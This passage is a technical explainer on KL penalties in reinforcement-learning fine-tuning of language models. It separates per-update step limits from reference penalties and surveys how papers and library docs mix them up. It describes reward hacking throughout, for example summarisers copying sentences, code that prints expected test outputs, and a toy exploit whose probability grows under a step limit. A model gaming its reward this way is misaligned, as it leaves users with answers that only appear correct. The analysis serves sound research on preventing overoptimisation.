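# KL penalties for training stability and KL penalties for safety: how the two are confused

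## Background: the two constraints and the failure each is meant to prevent

Developers usually finish training a language model with a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, some procedure scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. One risk is that a single oversized update can wreck the model's behaviour. Engineers guard against this with a *step limit*, which compares the model with the version of itself that wrote the latest batch of answers. Another risk is that a long run of updates can teach the model to exploit mistakes in the scoring, even if no single update is too large. Engineers guard against this with a *reference penalty*, which compares the model with a frozen copy, normally made before reinforcement learning began. Both comparisons use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and two of the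 founding papers write both coefficients with the same letter, β. An engineer who reports having "removed the KL term" could therefore have removed either safeguard.

### How reinforcement learning trains a language model

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities assigned to its tokens, so for any given prompt, the model defines a probability distribution over answers. In reinforcement learning, this distribution is called the *policy*, written $\pi$.

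Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an online textbook, sets out the training loop. The software draws a batch of prompts, generates answers from the policy, and computes a number for each answer, the reward. It then converts the reward into an advantage $A$, which is how much better this answer did than an average one. The weights $\theta$ move in the direction

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; A\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x),$$

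where $x$ is the prompt and $y$ the answer. The gradient term is the direction in weight space that makes $y$ more probable. A positive advantage moves the weights along it, a negative one moves them the opposite way. Then the software draws a new batch and does it all again, often thousands of times. At no point does this procedure supply a correct answer to copy. Everything comes through the score, which is why errors in the score matter so much.

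The score comes from a reward model, a second network trained to predict which answers people prefer. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained one on people's choices of the best of four answers. The model's output is a *proxy reward*. It stands in for the *true reward*, the quality people actually want, which nobody can compute millions of times during training. *Reward hacking* means raising the proxy reward by exploiting its errors while the true reward stagnates or falls. Researchers also call this overoptimization. It is a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

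Ziegler and colleagues' summarisation models are an early and somewhat ambiguous example. They became what the paper calls "smart copiers", lifting whole sentences from the source text and skipping irrelevant openings. Labellers preferred the results even to human-written reference summaries. Copying is an easy way to be accurate, and the instructions penalised inaccuracy but not copying, so the models may have done the task as specified. But the researchers suspected that some labellers checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy, in which case the models had learned to pass that test.

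For mathematics and programming, developers now often replace the learned score with a *rule-checked reward*, a fixed test of whether the final answer matches the reference or the code passes its unit tests. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calls training on such "verifiable" rewards a dominant paradigm for improving reasoning. A learned score can degrade as the policy changes, but a fixed test doesn't, because it gives the same result for an answer no matter which model wrote it. The test is still a proxy, since a program that just prints the expected outputs will pass the unit tests.

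### KL divergence and its two directions

For two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same outcomes,

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\,\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. KL divergence is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. As Lambert points out, it doesn't meet the formal requirements of a distance, though people call it "KL distance". For example, swapping $P$ and $Q$ can change the value.

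Take a prompt with only two possible answers, a plain one and an odd one. The reference model $\pi_0$ gives the plain answer 99% of the time and the odd one 1%. After some training the policy $\pi$ gives each half the time. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.99}+0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.01}\approx 1.61 \text{ nats},$$

while $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$ comes to only 0.64. Now suppose instead that the reference model splits evenly and the policy has nearly abandoned the odd answer, at 99% to 1%. The two values trade places: $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$ is 0.64 and $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$ is 1.61. If the policy abandons the odd answer completely, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$ stops at $\ln 2$, about 0.69, and $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$ goes to infinity.

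The reverse direction, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$, heavily penalizes a policy that often does what the reference model almost never does, but only lightly penalizes one that drops some of the reference model's behaviors. The forward direction, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$, penalizes dropped behaviors more heavily than new ones. Reference penalties normally use the reverse direction, which seems right if the worry is strange answers that happen to score well. Step limits usually use the forward direction, measured from the last policy, but the choice hardly matters there because the two directions nearly agree for small changes. Moving from an even split to 52–48 gives a KL of about 0.0008 nats in either direction.

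### The step limit: one batch supports only a small update

The answers in a batch come from the last policy, $\pi_{\text{old}}$, and they are informative about that policy and others very like it. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (TRPO), made this precise. In their setting a state $s$ is whatever the agent faces when it acts. For a language model that is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the action $a$ is the next token. The expected reward $\eta$ of a new policy is exactly

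$$\eta(\pi)=\eta(\pi_{\text{old}})+\sum_s d_{\pi}(s)\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,A_{\text{old}}(s,a),$$

where $d_\pi(s)$ is how often the *new* policy reaches state $s$, with later states counting for less, and $A_{\text{old}}$ is the advantage under the old one. The trouble is $d_\pi$. The batch contains only states that the old policy reached. TRPO therefore swaps in $d_{\pi_{\text{old}}}$ and optimises the resulting surrogate, $L(\pi)$.

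The surrogate matches the true objective in value and slope at $\pi_{\text{old}}$, but becomes less accurate as the policy moves away from that point. Suppose the old policy rarely began a proof by contradiction, but got good results when it did. That opening then gets a high advantage in the batch, based on a handful of continuations. If the new policy opens *every* proof this way, it will spend most of its time in half-finished proofs that the batch barely covers.

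How small is small enough? The paper proves a lower bound,

$$\eta(\pi)\;\ge\; L(\pi)-C\cdot\max_s \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big),\qquad C=\frac{4\gamma\,A_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

in which $\gamma$ is the discount on future reward and $A_{\max}$ the largest advantage in absolute value. Any update that raises the right-hand side above its starting value must improve the policy. But $C$ is enormous: at $\gamma=0.99$ it is nearly 40,000 times $A_{\max}$. Used literally, it would permit only minuscule steps, so the researchers replaced the penalty with a constraint, and the worst case over states with an average:

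$$\text{maximise } L(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_s\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{old}}\,\|\,\pi)\big]\le\delta .$$

That region around $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the trust region. The guarantee is much looser by this point, and $\delta$ is a setting the engineer picks.

Two years later Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (PPO), looked for something cheaper to run. Their main proposal never computes a KL divergence at all. For each sampled token, let $\rho=\pi(a\mid s)/\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)$ be the factor by which its probability has changed since the policy wrote the batch. PPO maximises the average of

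$$\min\big(\rho A,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big),$$

typically with $\varepsilon=0.2$.

Suppose the last policy gave a token probability 0.10 and the token's advantage is $+1$, so training raises its probability. At 0.12 the ratio reaches 1.2, the edge of the window. At 0.15 the unclipped term is 1.5 and the clipped term is still 1.2. The minimum is the constant 1.2, so the token's gradient is zero and it no longer contributes to the update. With an advantage of $-1$, training lowers the probability, and the gradient becomes zero below 0.08. Taking the minimum matters when a token's probability has moved the wrong way. If the advantage is $+1$ but updates driven by other tokens have lowered the probability to 0.05, the unclipped term is 0.5 and the clipped term is 0.8. The minimum is the unclipped 0.5, so the gradient is not zero and training can raise the probability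 again.

Clipping therefore limits the update less strictly than a constraint would. It cancels a token's own contribution to the update, but other tokens' contributions can still move that token's probability further because all tokens share the same weights. *Or Else* (Rane, Tyagi and Manry, 2026) notes that the clip imposes no hard bound on the optimiser's step, on KL divergence or on cumulative drift. Clipping also has no effect on the first gradient step after a new batch, when $\pi$ and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ are the same and every ratio is 1. Lambert gives one to four steps per batch as common practice, so in some runs clipping has little effect.

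The PPO paper also offers an explicit KL penalty as an alternative:

$$\rho A-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{old}}\,\|\,\pi).$$

(The paper calls the coefficient β, but this section uses λ to distinguish it from the reference penalty's coefficient.) After each policy update, the software measures the resulting KL divergence and compares it with a target. λ doubles if the divergence is more than 1.5 times the target and halves if it is less than the target divided by 1.5. With a target of 0.01 nats, λ doubles above 0.015 and halves below about 0.0067.

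Schulman and colleagues compared these variants on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. Without a limit, the average score was −0.39, worse than random, mainly because one task went very badly. Clipping at 0.2 scored 0.82, the adaptive penalty scored between 0.68 and 0.74 depending on its target, and a fixed penalty coefficient scored between 0.62 and 0.72. These results are decent evidence that a step limit prevents ruinous updates. The experiments couldn't test for reward hacking because the simulator's reward was both the training signal and the measure of success, which left no gap between proxy and true reward to exploit.

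Clipping can be treated as a KL penalty on divergence from $\pi_{\text{old}}$. *KLip-PPO* (Colletti and Holzinger, 2026) shows that a KL penalty whose coefficient varies from sample to sample reproduces the clip's gradient exactly, and the two losses gave indistinguishable training curves on five robot-control benchmarks.

### The reference penalty: a learned reward is reliable only near its training data

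Ziegler and colleagues ran PPO too, with four passes over each batch, and added something that PPO lacks. They replaced the reward $r(x,y)$ with

$$R(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. Averaged over answers from the policy, the subtracted term is $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$. With $\beta=0.1$, an answer that has become a thousand times more probable than it was under $\pi_0$ loses $0.1\times\ln 1000\approx 0.69$ of its reward.

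The argument for the penalty starts from how the reward model is trained. In the simplest arrangement, people compare answers sampled from $\pi_0$, and the reward model learns to predict those comparisons. Its predictions should be decent on similar answers, but on very different ones it is extrapolating, and some of its scores will be far too high. A random sample of strange answers might not include many that are overrated, but the optimiser moves probability toward whatever scores well, which includes the overrated answers. Ziegler and colleagues describe the penalty as keeping the policy from moving too far from "the range where r is valid". They also used it to preserve variety in the output and, in their style tasks, to keep the text coherent and on topic.

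Their experiments partly test the argument. One can collect new data from the current policy instead of holding it near the old data. In the "online" version of their summarisation runs, people kept comparing fresh answers from the current policy, and the reward model was retrained 19 times. On summaries of Reddit posts, labellers preferred the online policy 71% of the time over one whose reward model had learned only from the starting model's answers. That second policy often wrote inaccurate summaries. On the style tasks, which needed only about 5,000 comparisons, fresh data made no visible difference. So a stale learned reward is a problem, but its severity depends on the task.

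The strength of the penalty has a neat mathematical reading. Lambert derives the policy that maximises the penalised reward:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

With a reference penalty, the optimal policy is the reference model reweighted by the reward. One extra point of reward multiplies an answer's weight by $e^{1/\beta}$, which is 2.7 when β is 1 and about 22,000 when β is 0.1. If the reward model gives that point by mistake, the answer's weight still grows by the same factor. The reference penalty changes which policy is optimal, but a step limit only affects how training reaches that policy, because the optimum does not depend on the last policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$.

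The two constraints are easy to confuse because both can be enforced by adjusting a coefficient called β to hold a KL divergence at a target. PPO's adaptive penalty works this way, and Ziegler and colleagues did the same in some runs, though they changed β by at most 2% at a time. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) warns that PPO's implicit penalty is relative to a recent policy, not the initial one.

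### GRPO: both constraints in one line

The clearest place to see the two constraints side by side is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and which developers now use widely for training models to reason. For each prompt the last policy writes a group of $G$ answers. The objective is

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\underset{i}{\mathrm{avg}}\;\,\underset{t}{\mathrm{avg}}\;\Big\{\underbrace{\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_i\big)}_{\text{learning signal with step limit}}\;-\;\underbrace{\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)}_{\text{reference penalty}}\Big\}\right].$$

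- $\rho_{i,t}=\pi/\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the probability ratio for token $t$ of answer $i$, as in PPO. The last policy enters here and only here, apart from having written the answers.
- $A_i$ is the advantage: the answer's reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one answer out of four is correct and a rule-checked reward gives 1 for correct and 0 otherwise, the correct answer gets about $+1.73$ and each wrong one about $-0.58$. Every token in an answer shares the same value.
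- $\varepsilon$ sets the width of the clipping window, so it belongs to the step limit.
- β weighs the divergence from the reference model. GRPO subtracts this term directly in the objective, whereas Ziegler and colleagues put it inside the reward. In practice the software estimates the divergence from the sampled tokens.
- The two averages, written "avg", run over the $G$ answers in the group and over the tokens in each answer.

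The paper's pseudocode updates the two comparison points in nested loops. The inner loop sets $\pi_{\text{old}}$ to a copy of the current policy before every batch. The outer loop, which runs far less often, does the same to the reference model. This is called a reference reset, and the iterative version of GRPO combines it with further training of the reward model on answers from the newer policy. Doing both makes sense, since the region where the reward is reliable has presumably moved too. Resetting the reference while leaving the reward unchanged makes less obvious sense. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) lists the DeepSeek procedures and ProRL among the methods that reset the reference periodically.

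The main DeepSeekMath run used 64 answers per question, β = 0.04 and a single update after each round of sampling. With one update per round, every ratio equals 1 at the moment of the update, so the clip had no effect and the reference penalty was the only active constraint of the two in the formula. The reward in that run came from a learned model. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes a version of GRPO that keeps the same objective, including the penalty, but uses a verifier that marks each answer right or wrong.

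### A third comparison: the generating software and the training software

Since about 2025, another probability ratio has joined these two in large training systems. It causes collapses (sudden breakdowns in reward, output variety or numerical agreement) that can look like a failure of the step limit. These systems use an inference engine, such as vLLM or SGLang, to generate answers quickly and a separate trainer, such as FSDP or Megatron, to compute the gradients. The two programs round numbers differently and add them up in different orders, so they assign different probabilities to the same token even when their weights match exactly. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) reported that this gap quietly breaks the assumption that the training data come from the policy being trained.

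In *LongCat-Next* (2026), a technical report on a large model, the probabilities that the generating engine and the trainer gave to the same token typically differed by about 0.001. On rare tokens, though, the engine gave a probability above 0.4 and the trainer about 0.01. A few such tokens, sometimes just one, often triggered the collapse of a whole sequence. The problem is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which route each token through a few of many sub-networks, because a rounding error can change the routing. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025) recorded the routing choices during generation and reused them in training, which cut the average gap from the order of $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-4}$ and stabilised the run.

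Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, separate this effect cleanly from ordinary policy movement. Write $q$ for the probability that the generating engine used and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ for what the trainer computes from the engine's weights. Then for each token

$$\log\pi-\log q=\underbrace{(\log\pi-\log\pi_{\text{old}})}_{\text{policy lag}}+\underbrace{(\log\pi_{\text{old}}-\log q)}_{\text{numerical discrepancy}}.$$

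The lag grows as training updates the weights, especially in systems where the engine keeps generating with old weights. The numerical discrepancy stays roughly constant.

PPO's clip addresses the lag but not the discrepancy. In one of the experiments, a small model learned arithmetic puzzles from answers generated by a low-precision engine. PPO reached 26% accuracy on test problems, compared with 46.5% when the engine closely matched the trainer. It did no better than plain policy gradient, which has no clip. Corrections aimed at the discrepancy recovered most or all of the lost accuracy. To make such a correction, Yu and colleagues multiply the clipped term in the GRPO objective by an extra factor, $k=\pi_{\text{old}}/q$. Systems cap this factor or discard tokens where it is too far from 1. Corrections of this sort are now standard, and the training library verl documents them in its *Rollout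 Correction* guide.

A training run at scale may therefore compare the policy with three different things at once:

| Safeguard | Compares the policy with | When the comparison point changes | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step limit (trust region, PPO clip, or KL penalty with coefficient λ) | The last policy, $\pi_{\text{old}}$ | After every batch | Updates too large for the batch to support, and the collapse that can follow |
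| Reference penalty (coefficient β) | The reference model, $\pi_0$ | Normally never; some recipes reset it periodically | Reward hacking |
| Correction for the generating software | The same weights as the generating engine evaluates them, $q$ | Whenever the engine receives new weights | Gradients computed with the wrong probabilities, and the collapse that can follow |

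## How papers, manuals and textbooks describe the two constraints

The reference penalty originated outside PPO. Ziegler and colleagues credit it to Jaques and others, who had used KL penalties to keep fine-tuned models close to their pretrained versions. Within a few years, researchers were calling it a stabiliser, a defence against reward hacking and a trust region, sometimes in the same paragraph. Some of these descriptions are mistaken, but others correctly report that the penalty has several effects.

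### What the founding papers wanted from the penalty

A line of algebra shows how one term could give Ziegler and colleagues all that they wanted from it: variety, a reward model that stays valid, and coherent text. Write $H(\pi)$ for the entropy of the policy, which is high when the policy spreads its probability over many answers. Then

$$-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\beta H(\pi)+\beta\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\log \pi_0(y\mid x).$$

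The entropy term discourages the policy from giving the same answer every time. The sum favours answers that have high probability under the reference model, which tend to be coherent and to resemble the reward model's training data.

A KL penalty can be needed to keep text coherent even when the reward is treated as correct. In one experiment, Ziegler and colleagues optimised the output of a sentiment classifier directly and treated that output as the true reward. They kept the penalty because optimising the classifier's score alone would have produced incoherent text. The classifier measured only how positive a passage was, so the penalty had to enforce the part of the task that the reward left out, which was coherence.

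In some runs they fixed β. In others they let a controller adjust it by comparing the current divergence, $d=\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$, with a target $d^*$:

$$\beta_{\text{new}}=\beta\,\Big[1+0.1\cdot\mathrm{clip}\big(d/d^*-1,\;-0.2,\;0.2\big)\Big].$$

One set of their sentiment runs used a target of 8 nats. With that target, if the policy is 8.4 nats from the starting model, the relative error $d/d^*-1$ is 0.05 and β rises by 0.5%. At 10 nats, the relative error is 0.25, the clip cuts it to 0.2, and β rises by 2%, the most it can.

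Lambert, in *Lecture 10* (2026), traces this idea back to PPO's adaptive penalty. The two controllers measure different divergences, however. PPO's controller measures how far one update has moved the policy, and the measurement starts again from zero with every batch. Ziegler's measures the distance from the starting model, which can build up over the whole run. The settings differ accordingly. PPO's rule can double β after a single update, while Ziegler's needs at least 35 adjustments. The targets are far apart too: 8 nats over a 24-token continuation is about 0.33 nats per token, more than thirty times the 0.01 nats that worked best for PPO's adaptive penalty on simulated robots. (That comparison is rough, since a robot's action is not a token.)

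The controller's stated purpose was to make runs easier to compare, not to keep training stable or the model safe. Runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended up at quite different distances from the starting model, and the controller solved this by fixing the distance.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020) kept the penalty for two purposes, to deter the policy from "collapsing to a single mode" and to keep its outputs close to those the reward model has seen. It dealt with a stability problem by other means. PPO also trains a value function, a network that predicts future reward, and the paper gave this network its own weights to prevent its updates from "partially destroying the pretrained policy early in training". *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) introduces the penalty with only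 one reason, "to mitigate overoptimization of the reward model".

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022) separates the two constraints more clearly than other early papers. Bai and colleagues chose PPO to stabilise training. In the next sentence they add the reference penalty, following Stiennon, with a coefficient of 0.001, and remark that it "might actually be wholly unnecessary". Their figures support this, at least for a penalty this small. Their policies typically stayed within 100 nats of the starting model, so the penalty typically reduced the reward by no more than about 0.1. On their reward model's scale, when two answers differ by 0.1, the higher-scoring one is expected to be preferred 52.5% of the time.

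The runs still needed protection against reward hacking. Bai and colleagues split their comparison data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimised the policy against the first model. The two models' scores agreed early in training, but later the second model gave lower scores than the first, which is a sign of overoptimisation. They addressed this by collecting new comparisons on the improved policy's answers and retraining the reward model. The KL penalty whose usefulness they doubted was too weak to show much about whether a penalty would have helped.

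*Llama 2* (Touvron et al., 2023), the report on Meta's open-weight chat models, combines the two purposes. It calls the penalty "useful for training stability, and to reduce reward hacking", and cites Stiennon and Ouyang as having observed this before. But neither of those papers mentions training stability where it introduces the penalty, with the possible exception of Stiennon's worry about collapse to a single mode. That worry can count, because a policy that loses all variety has suffered a training failure. The entropy term above works against this collapse.

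The Llama 2 sentence can therefore be defended as a report of two effects, though its citations support it only loosely. It is harder to know how much the penalty contributed to stability, because the same runs also used PPO clipping at 0.2 and a cap on the size of the gradient. The team also rescaled the reward scores, partly for stability and partly to balance them against the penalty. To check for reward hacking, they compared their reward model with a more general one. They saw no divergence and guessed that repeated updates to the models might be the reason.

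### Texts that merge the two constraints

*RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024), a survey of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), puts the reference penalty in a subsection titled "Improving Training Stability" but explains it as a way to limit overoptimization of the reward. That explanation is right, so the heading is wrong, or at best incomplete. Anyone who scans the contents page for safeguards against reward hacking will miss the penalty.

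*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, gives the KL penalty a statistical role and an algorithmic one. Statistically, it keeps the policy near the region where the reward model was trained. Algorithmically, it acts as "a trust-region penalty" because it penalizes the policy for making unlikely answers more probable. This stretches the term, since the trust region in TRPO surrounds the last policy, moves with it, and marks where one can trust an estimate made from the latest batch. Zhao's region stays fixed around the reference model and marks where one can trust the reward.

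The looser usage is partly justified, since in both cases the region is where some approximation holds. Zhao also describes clipping separately, as a way to limit the size of an update, so the book does not confuse the mechanisms. But the shared name can lead a reader to confuse them. So can Zhao's later description of β as "a stability and alignment-strength parameter" in direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without reinforcement learning.

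*Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* goes a step further. This 2026 paper presents PPO as the solution to a constrained problem in which the policy must satisfy

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)\le\delta .$$

This constraint is nearly the same as TRPO's, down to the letter δ, except that it limits divergence from the initial model. It is wrong as a description of PPO alone, but a fair idealisation of PPO with a reference penalty. The paper's argument depends on the comparison model being fixed, because the paper objects that a fixed model restricts where later updates can go.

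The plainest error is in Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the documentation page for GRPO in TRL, a widely used open-source training library. After giving the clipped objective, the page says that clipping "ensures that updates do not deviate excessively from the reference policy". But the clipped ratio in that formula has $\pi_{\text{old}}$ in the denominator, and the reference model appears only in the separate KL term. Elsewhere on the page, "reference policy" means the fixed model in the KL term, so the phrase can't be read loosely here as whatever policy the ratio refers to.

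The same mistake appears in the page's description of SAPO, a variant that replaces the hard clip with a gradual one. The description states that GRPO cancels gradients "when the policy deviates too far from the reference". The list of logged metrics, however, correctly defines the clipping statistics with $\pi_{\text{old}}$. These passages come from the documentation as it stood when version 1.6.0 was the latest stable release.

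The slip matters more than most wording errors because of TRL's default settings. The default β is zero, so there is no reference penalty, and the default of one update per batch means that clipping has no effect. Nothing in the objective then holds the model near its starting point, but a user who believed the manual would think that clipping did. The log would not reveal the mistake either, since TRL records the distance to the reference model only when β is nonzero.

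### Texts that keep them apart

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that both constraints keep the policy "in regimes where the objective is accurate enough", but that they address errors in different parts of the objective. A step limit is needed because the advantage estimates come from data that another policy generated and can become unreliable. RLHF, they write, uses fresh data and has accurate advantages, but its reward is always somewhat wrong because of limited data and human bias, among other things. The reference penalty is mainly meant to limit the damage from those reward errors.

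A simple way to tell the two problems apart is to replace the old batch with a new one sampled from the current policy. The advantages are then reliable again, at least as estimates of the reward in use. But a reward model that overrates flattery will still overrate it, and the new batch only gives the optimiser more flattery to reinforce.

Even so, when Kwa and colleagues introduce the penalty formally, they write that it "can prevent unstable behavior or overfitting to the reward model". There is no contradiction here, since a term can have one main purpose and a useful side effect. (The paper's main result, that the penalty can fail when the reward's errors have heavy tails, is a claim about the main purpose.)

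Rane and colleagues state the distinction most directly, writing that the reference model and the last policy "serve different purposes". The reference model anchors training to the initial instruction-tuned model, while the last policy generates the batch and defines the probability ratio. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives only one motive for the penalty, which is to prevent reward hacking.

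*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a method that retrains the reward model between rounds and measures KL divergence from the previous round's policy instead of the first one. The paper acknowledges that the second change "effectively weakens the KL regularization". It therefore includes a control that uses the new KL term with the original reward model, to separate gains due to the better reward from gains due to weaker regularization. Researchers who thought of "the KL term" as one thing would have had no reason to run this control.

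### Why the mix-up is so easy

Shared notation adds to the confusion. Schulman and colleagues used β to weight PPO's penalty, Ziegler and colleagues used it to weight the reference penalty, and both uses continue. *Beyond Importance Sampling* (2026) uses PPO's doubling and halving rule almost unchanged, with β as the strength of a trust region. In *Stabilizing Policy Optimization via Logits Convexity* (2026), β also multiplies a divergence from the last policy, but the direction is $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{old}})$, the reverse of the PPO paper's. Written that way, PPO's penalty differs from the reference penalty only in a subscript.

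The notation also varies. Bai and colleagues call the reference penalty's coefficient $\lambda_{\text{KL}}$. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) describes the penalty as a way to "help stabilize results, preserve fluency, and mitigate reward hacking", and writes the coefficient as 1/β, so a larger β means a weaker penalty. In IcePop, one of the corrections for mismatched generating and training software, β is the upper bound on a probability ratio. The literature uses β in connection with all three of the comparisons that a large training run may make.

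The naming of controllers adds to the confusion. TRL had a class called AdaptiveKLController until a rewrite removed it. Lambert lists the class as derived from Ziegler's method, but the name would fit PPO's original rule equally well.

If a run uses its own starting point as the reference, the clip and the reference penalty measure movement from the same policy during the first update, because the last policy is still the initial model. The PPO paper plots the objective during this update on a simulated hopping robot, and according to the caption, the updated policy has "a KL divergence of about 0.02 from the initial policy". The initial policy there is $\pi_{\text{old}}$, which is correct only for the first update. From the second batch onward, the clip and the penalty measure movement from different policies.

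The choice of reference model can also turn one constraint into the other. Lambert writes in his textbook that the reference is usually the instruction-tuned model but "can also be a previous RL checkpoint". If an engineer used the checkpoint from one batch ago, the reference penalty would become a step limit, even though the code that computes it would stay the same.

Some implementations even put the last policy inside the reference penalty. Rane and colleagues spell this out for their PPO runs. The software computes the penalty on each token when it scores the batch, as

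$$\beta\,\big(\log\pi_{\text{old}}-\log\pi_0\big),$$

because at that point the last policy is the current one. The number then stays constant through all the gradient steps on that batch. It lowers the advantage of tokens that have already moved away from the reference, but it cannot react to an update in progress. A reader who sees $\pi_{\text{old}}$ in this formula could easily take it for a step limit, when in this form the penalty is particularly unsuited to being one.

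Training dashboards reduce these distinctions to a single curve labelled "kl". In TRL, it measures the distance to the reference model. In a lecture, Lambert advises practitioners to watch the KL curve because a very large value usually means a bug or a broken model, so he is using the distance to check stability. The same curve also indicates how far the policy has moved from the reward model's training data. The label doesn't distinguish between these two uses, but a sudden spike probably indicates instability, and a long, steady climb probably indicates movement away from that data.

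"Drift" is just as ambiguous. Rane and colleagues use "policy drift" for the average change in token probabilities relative to the policy that wrote the batch, but many others use it for distance from the initial model. One slide in Lambert's lecture combines the terms for the two constraints in its heading, "The trust region / KL pen. is moving on". The text below distinguishes the two kinds of drift, saying that long tool-using tasks and mismatched software make "drift from the sampler the binding failure, not drift from init".

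The last cause of the confusion is that each constraint helps a little with the other's purpose. The reference penalty's entropy term discourages a loss of variety, and its pull toward the initial model discourages incoherent text. Lambert reports that in TMax, a recipe for training agents that work in a computer terminal, a small KL penalty made collapses less severe, but it also lowered the reward, and the team eventually set β to zero. Researchers who list stability among the penalty's benefits are therefore describing a real effect, but the penalty does not check whether a particular update is larger than the batch can support.

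A tighter step limit can also help with safety, because it usually makes the policy move more slowly. After the same number of updates, the policy will tend to be closer to the reference model and will have had less opportunity to find the reward's errors. Touvron and colleagues trained for only 200 to 400 iterations and used held-out prompts to decide when to stop. In a run that short, slower movement can look a lot like protection, but the effect lasts only until someone trains for longer.

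## Small steps do not limit the total distance travelled

If every update solves its own optimisation problem perfectly, we can calculate exactly how far a step limit lets the policy move over a longer run. Real updates are imperfect because they rely on a few sampled answers, and the network may be unable to represent the ideal result. But assuming perfect updates rules out overshooting and collapse, so any drift that remains must come from the constraint itself.

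### One exploit under each penalty

Suppose that each update maximises the expected proxy reward minus a penalty on the distance from the last policy:

$$\pi_{t+1}=\arg\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t).$$

This is the reference-penalty problem with $\pi_t$ in the place of $\pi_0$, so the solution has the same form, $\pi_{t+1}\propto\pi_t\exp(r/\lambda)$. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization*, describe this procedure, known as policy mirror descent, and note that the developers of the Kimi K1.5 and K2 language models used an approximation of it. (PPO's own penalty uses the forward direction, which hardly matters for small steps.)

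The next update multiplies by the same factor again, and so does the one after that. After $n$ updates,

$$\pi_n\;\propto\;\pi_0\,\exp\!\left(\frac{n\,r}{\lambda}\right).$$

With a KL penalty towards a fixed reference model, the optimal policy is proportional to $\pi_0\exp(r/\beta)$. It stays the same however long training lasts, because every update solves the same problem. With a penalty that only limits each step away from the previous policy, the policy after $n$ steps is proportional to $\pi_0\exp(nr/\lambda)$. Both have the form $\pi_0\exp(c\,r)$, where $c$ measures how hard training has pushed on the reward. The reference penalty holds $c$ at $1/\beta$. Under the step limit, $c=n/\lambda$ grows without limit as training continues, and the policy's probability concentrates on the highest-scoring answers.

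In a simple example, a prompt has two possible answers, an honest one with proxy reward 0 and an exploit with proxy reward 1. The starting model gives the exploit a probability of 0.001. Raising the exploit's log-odds by $c$ multiplies its odds by $e^c$. With a reference penalty of β = 0.5, $c$ settles at $1/\beta = 2$, so the odds rise by a factor of 7.4 and the exploit's probability settles at 0.7%.

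Now drop the reference penalty and use a step limit with λ = 5, which looks ten times as strict. The exploit reaches the same 0.7% after 10 updates and then keeps going:

| Updates | Exploit's probability | KL of the latest update (nats) | Sum of the KL of all updates so far | KL from the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.7% | 0.0001 | 0.0007 | 0.008 |
| 20 | 5% | 0.0009 | 0.005 | 0.16 |
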